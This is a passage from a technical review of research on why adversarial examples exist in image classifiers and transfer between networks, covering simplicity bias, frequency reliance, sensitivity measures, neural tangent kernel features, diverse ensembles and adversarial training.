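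The networks are fragile on this dataset because they use only one of the 50 coordinates, and so lose about six-sevenths of the available margin. They would lose just as much if they used a single slab instead. Simplicity determines which coordinate they use, and therefore whether separate networks use the same one.

A simple feature with a wide gap would be robust. Suppose the linear coordinate ran only from 0.9 to 1 for positive examples and from −1 to −0.9 for negative ones, with the slabs unchanged. A network that used this coordinate alone would withstand any change smaller than 0.9. The best rule based on all 50 coordinates would withstand

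√(0.9² + 49 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.14

The network would be as biased towards simplicity as before but would lose only a fifth of the margin. For their adversarial training experiment, Shah and colleagues had to make the simple features brittle by giving them narrower gaps than the complex ones. Both their fragile and their robust MNIST-CIFAR networks apparently relied on the digit, so one simple feature can support both kinds of classifier.

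### One pair of features, two rankings

Whether simple features are brittle in photographs depends on what "simple" means. For example, two features might each determine the label. Feature A is 0.01 for positive examples and −0.01 for negative ones. Feature B is either 1 or −1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces needed | 1 | 2 |
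| Margin of the best rule | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Examples with an adversarial example within 0.1 | 100% | 0% |

Feature A is simpler if we count linear pieces, as Shah and colleagues do, but feature B is simpler by Arpit and colleagues' sensitivity measure. The results differ because counting pieces ignores distance.

Description length also doesn't measure how far an input must move to change the answer. "Is the number of ones odd?" is a short rule for inputs of any length, yet flipping any single bit reverses the answer. For binary inputs, some other measures of simplicity are more closely related to sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that a function's sensitivity to bit flips is mathematically tied to the depth of the decision tree that computes it, among other measures. Pixel changes also vary in size, so on images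 a function's simplicity by these measures can differ from its sensitivity.

We can therefore predict which features of a photograph are brittle only if simplicity means low frequency, low sensitivity or early learning, and not if it means having few pieces or a short description.

### Coarse and fine detail

Fourier analysis treats an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes, and high-frequency waves carry fine texture and sharp edges. If the simple features are the low-frequency ones and are also brittle, attacks should work mainly by changing low frequencies. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) found instead that attacks concentrated on high frequencies, that low-frequency features were more robust, and that ordinary networks relied more on high frequencies than robust networks did.

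This may be because photographs vary much less in their fine detail than in their coarse content, and features along which images vary little are easy to reverse. The same link appears between classes. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that in an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the easiest class to attack depended mainly on high frequencies and the hardest on low ones.

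But relying on coarse, low-frequency content does not make a network robust. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that attacks on an ordinary network spread evenly over all frequencies. They looked high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, which have little energy at high frequencies. The network was fragile in every band except perhaps the very lowest, and filtering out the high frequencies did not make it robust. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested a network whose predictions could depend only on low frequencies and found it had no resistance to a standard 20-step attack. Adversarially trained networks also relied on low frequencies, so they must have extracted something different from the same band.

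Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered altered images to find which frequencies make an attack harmful. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks classified altered and unaltered CIFAR-10 images about equally well. As they restored higher frequencies, accuracy on the altered images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy to attacks even when only the lowest frequencies remained. The difference between architectures held across three datasets and four attacks.

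Attacks on transformers therefore partly exploit coarse content, while attacks on convolutional networks hardly use it. If the two architectures are vulnerable in different frequency bands, attacks should transfer less well between them than between networks of the same architecture.

### Steering networks towards a frequency band

These studies mostly compare existing networks, so they cannot show whether a preference for coarse content causes robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested for causation by changing the preference. They started with networks trained both to classify ImageNet images and to make their internal activity resemble recordings from the human visual cortex. Such networks are more robust than ordinary ones, especially when the recordings come from later stages of visual processing.

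Shao and colleagues estimated how much a network relied on a band by measuring the share of an attack's energy in that band. They then compared this share with robustness across seven of these networks and several controls.

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The best predictor of robustness was reliance on the middle frequency band, from 28 to 56 cycles, which earlier work had identified as the band people need to recognize objects. So robustness does not simply fall as frequency rises.

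Shao and colleagues then trained new networks with 30% or 50% of the images replaced by versions that kept structure only in a chosen frequency band. Steering networks towards the middle band did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so, despite the correlation of 0.98. Steering them towards low frequencies helped modestly, although it changed their frequency reliance much more than the brain recordings had. The researchers conclude that the shift in frequency is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations.

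The low-frequency result matters most for the simplicity account. A stronger preference for coarse content made networks slightly more robust, but it should have made them less robust if simple features are brittle, as the account assumes.

### Why the frequency studies conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the datasets. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained networks under constraints that made them use particular frequency ranges (*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*). With the same constraint, accuracy under attack varied by up to 41 percentage points across datasets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its counterpart trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks used to measure this also differed, with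 limits of 4/255 and 8/255 per pixel.

"High frequency" also means different things on these two datasets. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so its finest possible stripes have 16 cycles per image. On the ImageNet scale that Shao and colleagues used, which runs to 112 cycles, all the detail in a CIFAR-10 image falls in the lower bands. A finding about high frequencies on CIFAR-10 may therefore concern content that would count as coarse on ImageNet.

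Other findings conflict because the studies used different attacks. A 2019 study claimed that training on low-frequency perturbations does not protect a network against them. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) objects that this claim was not based on adversarial perturbations. In its experiments, training on adversarial perturbations confined to low frequencies gave good protection against low-frequency attacks on several datasets. Networks trained against middle- or high-frequency perturbations withstood a wider range of attacks than those trained against low-frequency ones.

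*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes studies in which ordinary adversarial training left networks more vulnerable to low-frequency changes, because the training attacks were mostly high-frequency. So the robustness of coarse features depends partly on which attacks were used in training. Chang and colleagues varied the simplicity bias of CLIP and also found that its effect on robustness depended on the kind of attack.

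The survey also reports that successful universal perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they attack a simple, coarse feature. It also seems to conflict with the bird shapes and animal heads that Park and colleagues saw in their universal perturbations, although those perturbations targeted a chosen class, and a recognizable shape can still contain many sharp edges.

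### Functions that change little

If "simple" means insensitive to small changes, simple functions are by definition robust to the kind of changes measured. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) treats simpler functions as inherently more robust. However, most sensitivity measures use random changes, while an attacker chooses the most harmful one.

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, proved a link between sensitivity and robustness to noise for functions of yes-or-no inputs. Suppose that at any input, at most s single-bit flips would change the function's output. If noise leaves each bit alone with probability q and otherwise redraws it at random, the output changes with probability at most

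½ (1 − q^(s²))

With q = 0.99, this is about 4% when s is 3 and 32% when s is 10. The guarantee does not cover attackers. A function that returns the first bit has s = 1, the lowest value for any non-constant function, but an attacker who can flip one bit can always reverse the output.

For images, Vasudeva and colleagues added random noise to one patch at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. On CIFAR-10, it changed for 37% of patches with DenseNet-121 and 8.3% with ResNet-18, both convolutional networks, but for at most 0.5% with two vision transformers. All the networks fitted the training data about equally well. ConvMixer, a convolutional network that divides images into patches like the transformers, also scored 8.3%, so working with patches does not explain the difference. The gap was smaller among larger networks already trained on ImageNet, where the prediction changed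 for 1.9% of patches with a transformer and 3.4% with a convolutional network.

The transformers were also more accurate on almost all of 14 ordinary corruptions, including blur, noise and simulated weather. Training a transformer with added noise lowered its sensitivity and raised its accuracy further, particularly on noisy and blurred images. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) had found a similar advantage on ImageNet, where a transformer scored 58.9% on corrupted images and a convolutional network scored 52.0%, although both scored about 81% on clean ones.

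None of these tests used adversarial attacks, which in high dimensions need much smaller changes than random noise does. In d dimensions, typically only about 1/√d of a random change's length points towards the nearest boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so near a flat boundary an attacker's change can be about 1/55 as long as random noise with the same effect. Chen and colleagues attacked three ordinary vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and all three fell to 0% accuracy, as did the convolutional networks. A preference for low sensitivity to noise was evidently not enough to protect the transformers.

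### Choosing between a sparse rule and an insensitive one

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested which of two perfectly predictive rules a small transformer would learn from sequences of tokens. Under the sparse rule, one special token marks each class. Under the frequent rule, each class has many tokens, and the label is the class with more tokens in the sequence. The sparse rule is simpler if simplicity means depending on few kinds of token.

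In one dataset, every sequence contained three copies of the special token, and the frequent tokens favoured the correct class by only 3 to 2. Replacing one token could reverse that majority but could not remove all the special tokens, so the sparse rule was less sensitive, and the network learned it. In another dataset, each sequence contained one copy of the special token, and the majority was 12 to 5. Replacing one token could now remove the special token but not reverse the majority, and the network learned the frequent rule, although that rule depends on many more kinds of token.

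In both datasets, the network preferred the rule that was harder to disturb, the opposite of what the premise requires. This result comes from a network with a single attention layer on artificial data. A later paper, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, supports the preference by showing that functions sensitive to single-bit flips occupy a vanishingly small region of a transformer's possible weights.

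The preference for less sensitive rules can hinder learning. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on inputs with noisy bits typically failed to learn the true rule because they favoured less sensitive ones. On such inputs, the rule that makes the fewest errors is often less sensitive than the true one. LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, also failed, but because they overfitted. A bias towards low sensitivity also need not help on real data, according to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024).

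### Features that networks learn first

Defining simple features as those that networks learn early risks circularity, but in one idealized case researchers can calculate the learning order before training starts. When a network is extremely wide and takes very small training steps, each weight barely changes. The trained network then predicts a new input's label from that input's similarity to the training inputs. This similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture but not on the training data.

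Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this kernel to split a network's prediction into features. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, with eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. Feature i is

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) × (k(x)·vᵢ) × (vᵢ·y)

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, and y lists their labels. The features add up to the fully trained network's prediction. On the training inputs, after time t the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λᵢt) of feature i, in suitable units of time. Features with large eigenvalues therefore come first.

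Later features might be brittle because the factor 1/λᵢ magnifies small differences between inputs. In a linear model, each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance of the images in one direction. If the standard deviations in two directions are 2 and 0.1, the model learns the first feature 400 times faster, and that feature is also harder to reverse.

Tsilivis and Kempe measured how accurately each feature alone predicted the label, with and without an attack, on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 cars and planes. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. One seemed to capture an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues still predicted the label but were not robust, and looked random to people. The pattern was similar for fully connected and convolutional kernels. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved that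 the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

By this definition, the simplest features are the most robust, contrary to the premise, and networks become fragile as they learn later ones. Nakkiran's network, trained on noisy black and white images, also became fragile only later in training.

But discarding the later features does not solve the problem. When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the most robust features, they gained some robustness on cars and planes, but on the ten MNIST digits they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. Adversarial training appears to do more than select among existing features. In convolutional networks of ordinary size, it changed the kernel quickly at the start of training and gave more weight to the top 20 eigenvectors than standard training did.

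### Attacks computed before training

The kernel also lets an attacker compute adversarial examples from the architecture and the training data, without access to a trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe tried these on networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units. The kernel's attacks reduced accuracy about as much as attacks with full access to the network did, and eventually reduced it to zero on cars and planes. Networks with different random starts had nearly the same loss gradients, all close to the kernel's.

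In this setting, attacks transfer because every network approximates the same function, which the architecture and data together determine. The networks share the brittle late features as well as the robust early ones, and they do not have to rely on a single feature. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the kernel might also explain transfer between networks of different depths, since the formulas for deeper fully connected networks build on those for shallower ones.

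The attack experiments cover only wide networks trained in a way that hardly changes their kernel. Shah and colleagues' theorem describes training in which the features change, so features may not be learned in the same order as with a fixed kernel.

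## Does changing what networks prefer change how attacks transfer?

If networks share a weakness because they prefer the same simple features, strengthening that preference should make attacks transfer better, and pushing networks towards different features should make attacks transfer worse. Researchers have tried both, but seldom mainly to study transfer.

### Strengthening the bias in CLIP models

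Chang and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They took two versions of CLIP, which process images with a ResNet-50 and a deeper ResNet-101, and replaced every ReLU with

0.5·x·σ(βx/(1 − β)) + 0.5·(1 − β)·ln(1 + e^(x/(1 − β)))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At β = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. At β = 0.7 the slope rises gradually, over about one unit on either side of zero. They then trained each network for ten more passes on CIFAR-10.

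To measure the bias, they took pairs of images from different classes and gradually blended one frequency band of the second image into the first, leaving the other bands unchanged. They recorded the network's sensitivity to each band, meaning how much its score moved for a change of a given size. Their measure is the sensitivity to the lowest quarter of frequencies divided by the sensitivity to the highest fifth. The ratio keeps a network from looking complex merely because all its outputs are large.

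The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative method, and limited the total change to 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In the transfer tests, only the source network had a changed β, and the target kept its ordinary ReLU.

| Source network | β | Bias ratio | Source's accuracy under its own attack | Other network's accuracy under the same source's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
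| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 1.59 | 41.21% | 55.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 40.68% | 54.80% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 28.07% | 54.36% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 2.39 | 26.59% | 53.54% |
| ResNet-101 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 33.94% | 53.85% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 35.51% | 54.43% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 22.43% | 52.95% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.68% | 52.75% |

For both source networks, the version with the strongest bias produced the attacks that transferred best, as the simplicity account predicts. The target never changed, so the size of its gradients cannot explain the difference, and the attacks must have become better suited to it.

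The effect is small, however. ResNet-101 scored 96.87% on unaltered images. The attack from the ordinary ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy by 41.6 points, and the attack from the most biased version lowered it by 43.3, about 4% more. With 5,000 adversarial examples per figure, sampling error alone is about 0.7 points, which is larger than most of the differences between successive values of β. With a single-step attack, accuracy fell by a similar amount between the ordinary and most biased versions, from 61.87% to 60.61%, which makes it less likely that the effect is due to chance.

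At β = 0.9, however, ResNet-101's attacks transferred slightly worse than at β = 1. Chang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the source network had become more robust. The bias ratio also does not follow transfer closely for this network. At β = 0.8, the ratio was almost the same as at β = 1, yet the attacks transferred better. The researchers suspect that numerical instability distorted that ratio.

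The experiment may also underestimate the effect of the bias. OpenAI had trained both networks with the ordinary ReLU before Chang and colleagues' experiment, and ten passes through CIFAR-10 probably left most of the original features in place. The two networks therefore had much in common at every value of β. A more demanding test would train both source and target from random weights, with the same strength of bias in each.

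### Simpler networks or smoother gradients?

Smoothing the activation function changes what a network prefers, but it also makes the gradient change more gradually. PGD uses the gradient at each step to predict the loss a short distance away, and that prediction is more accurate when the gradient changes gradually. A smoothed network could therefore produce better attacks even if it used the same features as before. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) lists linearizing the source network among the ways earlier researchers had made attacks transfer better.

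The results for direct attacks give some reason to take this explanation seriously. PGD left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 41.21% accuracy. Another attack in the same study, which differs from PGD mainly in starting from the unaltered image instead of a random nearby point, left it with 88.29%. Chen and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to zero, so these attacks were evidently missing many adversarial examples. Part of the fall from 41.21% to 26.59% may have occurred because smoothing helped PGD find adversarial examples that already existed.

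Two other results suggest that smoother gradients are not the full explanation. One attack in the study, Pixle, rearranges pixels and uses only the network's scores, so it does not benefit from smoother gradients. ResNet-50's accuracy under Pixle still fell from 15.56% at β = 1 to 3.64% at β = 0.7, although it rose slightly at 0.9. Chang and colleagues also changed the bias in a vision transformer by rescaling the weights in its normalization layers, which involved no smoothing. As the bias ratio rose from 2.64 to 3.31, accuracy under PGD fell from 32.54% to 17.33%, but accuracy under Pixle stayed between 90% and 93%. They did not include the transformer in the transfer tests, so those tests do not separate the effect of the bias from that of smoother gradients.

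One way to separate these explanations would be to swap the activation function only while computing the attack, leaving the trained weights unchanged. If transfer improved as much as in the original experiment, smoother gradients would be enough to explain the improvement.

### Penalizing networks for agreeing

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, worked in the opposite direction. They trained 32 classifiers side by side on the same data, and added to the usual loss a penalty for every pair of classifiers:

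λ × sum over training examples of (∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ)

Here ∇gᵢ is the gradient of classifier i's highest class score with respect to its input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two classifiers that respond in the same way to the same feature have aligned gradients, which increases the penalty. This discourages all 32 classifiers from relying on the simplest feature.

They tested this on an extension of MNIST-CIFAR. Each image is a collage of four blocks: an MNIST digit, an item of clothing, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photographed house number. During training, any one block is enough to predict the label. At test time, they randomized all but one block to see which blocks a network could use. Ordinary networks used only the MNIST digit. In five repetitions with 32 networks each, and with several popular regularizers, no network did better than guessing on the other three blocks. Collections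 trained with the penalty learned patterns that ordinary training had ignored.

Diversity makes some networks less accurate on this dataset. When Teney and colleagues trained networks on one informative block at a time, the digit was the easiest to learn and the CIFAR-10 photograph the hardest, so a network that relies on the photograph instead of the digit will make more mistakes on new images. They wanted to pick out one classifier that would still work when the simple pattern failed, rather than use all 32 together.

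Attacks should not transfer between a classifier that uses only the digit and one that uses only the photograph, as with networks that use different coordinates of MS-5. Teney and colleagues did not attack their networks. They mention adversarial robustness as a possible benefit and cite Kariyappa and colleagues, who had made an ensemble more robust by making its members' gradients less aligned.

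*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that later tests found such ensembles still highly non-robust, despite their earlier success. The same was true of ensembles trained to disagree about the less likely classes.

A penalty on gradients applies only at the training images, so two gradients at right angles there may line up again a short distance away, where the attack ends up. Even a penalty that worked perfectly would offer limited protection against an attack on the whole ensemble. If N networks have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, the gradient of their average output is shorter than each single gradient by a factor of √N. An attacker therefore needs a change √N times as large to have the same effect, which for three networks is only about 1.7 times as large.

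### Training networks to have different weaknesses

Yang and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between weaknesses directly. Given two images, such as a cat and a truck, their method searches for a slightly altered truck image that produces nearly the same activity as the cat image in one hidden layer of network A. The altered image still looks like a truck, but A tends to classify it as a cat, so the alteration isolates something that A wrongly responds to. If network B also classifies it as a cat, the two networks share that weakness.

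Training uses the same altered images. After ordinary training on unaltered photographs, each network in the ensemble learns to give the correct label, here "truck", to images altered against all the others:

minimize over fᵢ: sum over j ≠ i of L(fᵢ, image altered against fⱼ, true label)

The networks take turns, so each keeps moving away from the others' current weaknesses. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) explains that the practical version drops the original objective's separate loss on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues argue that this is safe because the altered images are so close to the unaltered ones.

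Yang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with small ResNets as members, and found that it nearly eliminated transfer within the ensemble. It also made the ensemble much harder to fool with attacks made for outside networks, without a significant loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Adding more members made the ensemble even more robust. Each member could remain fragile by itself. They added ordinary adversarial training when they wanted protection against an attacker with full access.

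This is the clearest example of an intervention that reduces transfer between image classifiers, and it bears on the dispute about the data. The networks had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, yet they ended up with different weaknesses and nearly the usual accuracy, so CIFAR-10 must contain several sets of brittle features that work about equally well. Ordinary training somehow leads separate networks to overlapping sets. A preference for simple features is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not measure whether the features the networks gave up were simpler than those they used instead.

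Another possible explanation is that a network that must resist attacks made for many others learns some robust features, as it would in adversarial training. Yang and colleagues think this is not the main explanation, because a network can satisfy the objective with brittle features that the others do not use, and because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy more. It becomes more plausible as the ensemble grows and each member has more attacks to withstand.

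*TRS* (2021) trains networks to be smooth and to have diverse gradients. Its loss adds a penalty for every pair of networks to their average classification loss, with adjustable weights that trade accuracy against robustness. Smoothness makes the gradient at an image a better guide to the region around it. Smoothing should therefore help attacks transfer between networks with aligned gradients, which could explain why Chang and colleagues found that attacks from smoother networks transferred slightly better. But if the networks' gradients point in different directions, smoothing should keep them different over the whole distance an attack can cover.

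### Adversarially trained networks share more

Adversarial training also changes what networks prefer, because it penalizes them for using brittle features. Studies have found that adversarially trained networks have more in common with one another than ordinary networks do, even though this training should reduce transfer if brittle features are what networks share.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) assembled 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They made attacks on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet photographs, so lower accuracy means the attacks transferred better.

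| Attack made for | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The two columns are hard to compare because most of the adversarially trained networks classified only about 60% to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly. Within each column the targets are the same, and in both columns attacks from adversarially trained networks did more damage. Awad and colleagues suggest an explanation based on which pixels most affect a network's output. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network responded to the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded to feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the bird's body should affect any network that recognizes birds by their bodies.

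The attacks in this study could change each pixel by up to 16/255, eight times the limit used in training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) objects to changes this large because they may damage the picture itself, which would reduce any network's accuracy whether or not it shared a weakness with the network the attack was designed on. The paper reports that, at that size, PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time, while attacks on an adversarially trained transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time.

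They therefore reduced the limit to 4/255 and counted only images that every network had classified correctly before the attack. Attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 now fooled the other ordinary networks 2.8% of the time. Among four adversarially trained networks, the average was 5.8%, but these networks are also hard to fool directly. Even attacks with full access to the target succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. On average, transferred attacks succeeded about 18% as often as direct attacks on the same target.

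Attacks rarely transferred between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, even when the networks shared an architecture. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in systems that answer questions about images. Attacks made through the ordinary CLIP image encoder succeeded at most 0.6% of the time on three adversarially trained encoders. Attacks transferred among those three succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, while even direct attacks on them succeeded only about 13% of the time.

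To see why, Wang and colleagues reduced each network's input gradient to a three-valued map showing whether raising each colour value would raise the loss, lower it or barely change it. The cosine similarity between different networks' maps was near zero when one or both networks were ordinary, but consistently positive when both were adversarially trained.

### A problem for simple, brittle features

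The gradients of ordinary networks barely align, but they do align once training has discouraged brittle features. This counts against the idea that all ordinary networks depend on one simple, brittle feature. If they did, their gradients would be nearly parallel, as they are on LMS-5, and adversarial training should remove both the feature and the transfer of attacks. The same evidence counts against pure feature averaging, which also predicts that all ordinary networks share one harmful direction.

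Defenders of the simplicity account can reasonably reply that gradients that look unrelated may still share a direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.04 would look like zero on a chart but would be more than ten times what chance produces. It could arise if each network's gradient were mostly its own but had a component, one fifth as long as the gradient, along a direction that all the networks share, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. An attack on one network would then move the image along the shared direction by a fifth of the attack's size. Small attacks would not transfer, but attacks five times as large as the shared feature's margin could reverse that feature in every network. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that enlarged attacks transfer much better.

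Springer and colleagues provide some evidence for a shared part of this kind. They attacked ResNet-50 networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training, and counted an attack as successful only if the target network predicted the attacker's chosen class. The attacks could again change each pixel by at most 16/255. The first column gives the Euclidean size of the attacks used in training.

| Attack size in the source's training | Success on VGG16 | Success on a vision transformer | Success on CLIP |
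|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Attacks on ordinary networks succeeded most often when they were made using a slightly robust network, and less often when that source network was more robust than that. But attacks on adversarially trained networks kept succeeding more often as the source became more robust.

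Springer and colleagues also altered images until the source network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a different image, then checked whether other networks represented the two images similarly. For one target, Xception, the similarity was 0.46 when the source was an ordinary network, 0.59 when it was slightly robust and 0.40 when it was highly robust. They conclude that the features of ordinary networks either overlap only slightly or overlap in just a few highly vulnerable ones.

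The second possibility is close to what the simplicity account requires. Each ordinary network might combine a few shared features with many brittle, private ones. A little adversarial training would remove the private features, so attacks would act on the shared ones, while heavy adversarial training would remove some of the shared features too. Crawford and colleagues' distinction between bugs and features of the data fits this explanation, as does their finding that sharpness-aware training removes mainly the bugs. But nobody has shown that the shared features are the simplest ones. The explanation also requires abandoning Shah and colleagues' extreme simplicity bias, under which a network has no private features.

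Another explanation is that adversarially trained networks are also biased towards simplicity. The training rules out most features, and the networks may then all learn the simplest of those that remain. This fits the results of Shah and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks apparently still relied on the MNIST digit. It would explain why such networks share so much, but the simple features they share would be robust, so the brittleness of ordinary networks would have to have some other cause.

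### Same function, different representations

Part of the disagreement between networks could in principle be superficial. Two networks may compute the same function but represent images differently in their hidden layers, so comparing those layers would make the networks look less alike than they are. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) worked out what this means for attacks.

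Write a network's output as f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the activity of a hidden layer with H units and w holds the output weights. A second network uses the same layer transformed by an invertible matrix Q:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)  and  w̃ = Qᵀw

The two transformations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, including adversarial ones. Attacks therefore transfer perfectly between them.

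Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the hidden layer. The first network's output moves by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. For a given Euclidean size, the best attack on the first network points along w, and the share of its effect that carries over is

R = w·Qw / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, R is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√H. With 512 hidden units that is about 0.04, and the chance that R exceeds 0.2 in either direction is less than one in ten thousand. So two networks can be identical in everything they do and still not share attacks on their hidden layers.

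To test whether trained networks behave this way, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They computed a single perturbation to make the attacked networks assign 20 images of one class to another class. Perturbations added to the images worked almost as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, while those added to a hidden layer succeeded against the attacked networks but mostly failed on new ones. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Attacking up to seven networks at once did not improve transfer.

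The limits on these perturbations ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit would allow an obvious change. The input attacks may then have transferred partly because their perturbations resembled the target class. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is also less simple than in the proof, because real networks differ by more than a rotation.

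The simplicity account concerns which input features a network responds to, so dissimilar hidden layers are no evidence against it. But differences in hidden layers alone cannot explain the near-zero agreement that Wang and colleagues found. They compared gradients with respect to the input, which would be identical for two networks that computed the same function, however differently they represented it. Differences between networks' hidden layers don't affect Springer and colleagues' test either, because it compares two images within the same target network. Ordinary networks therefore respond differently to small changes in an image, even when they give the image the same label.
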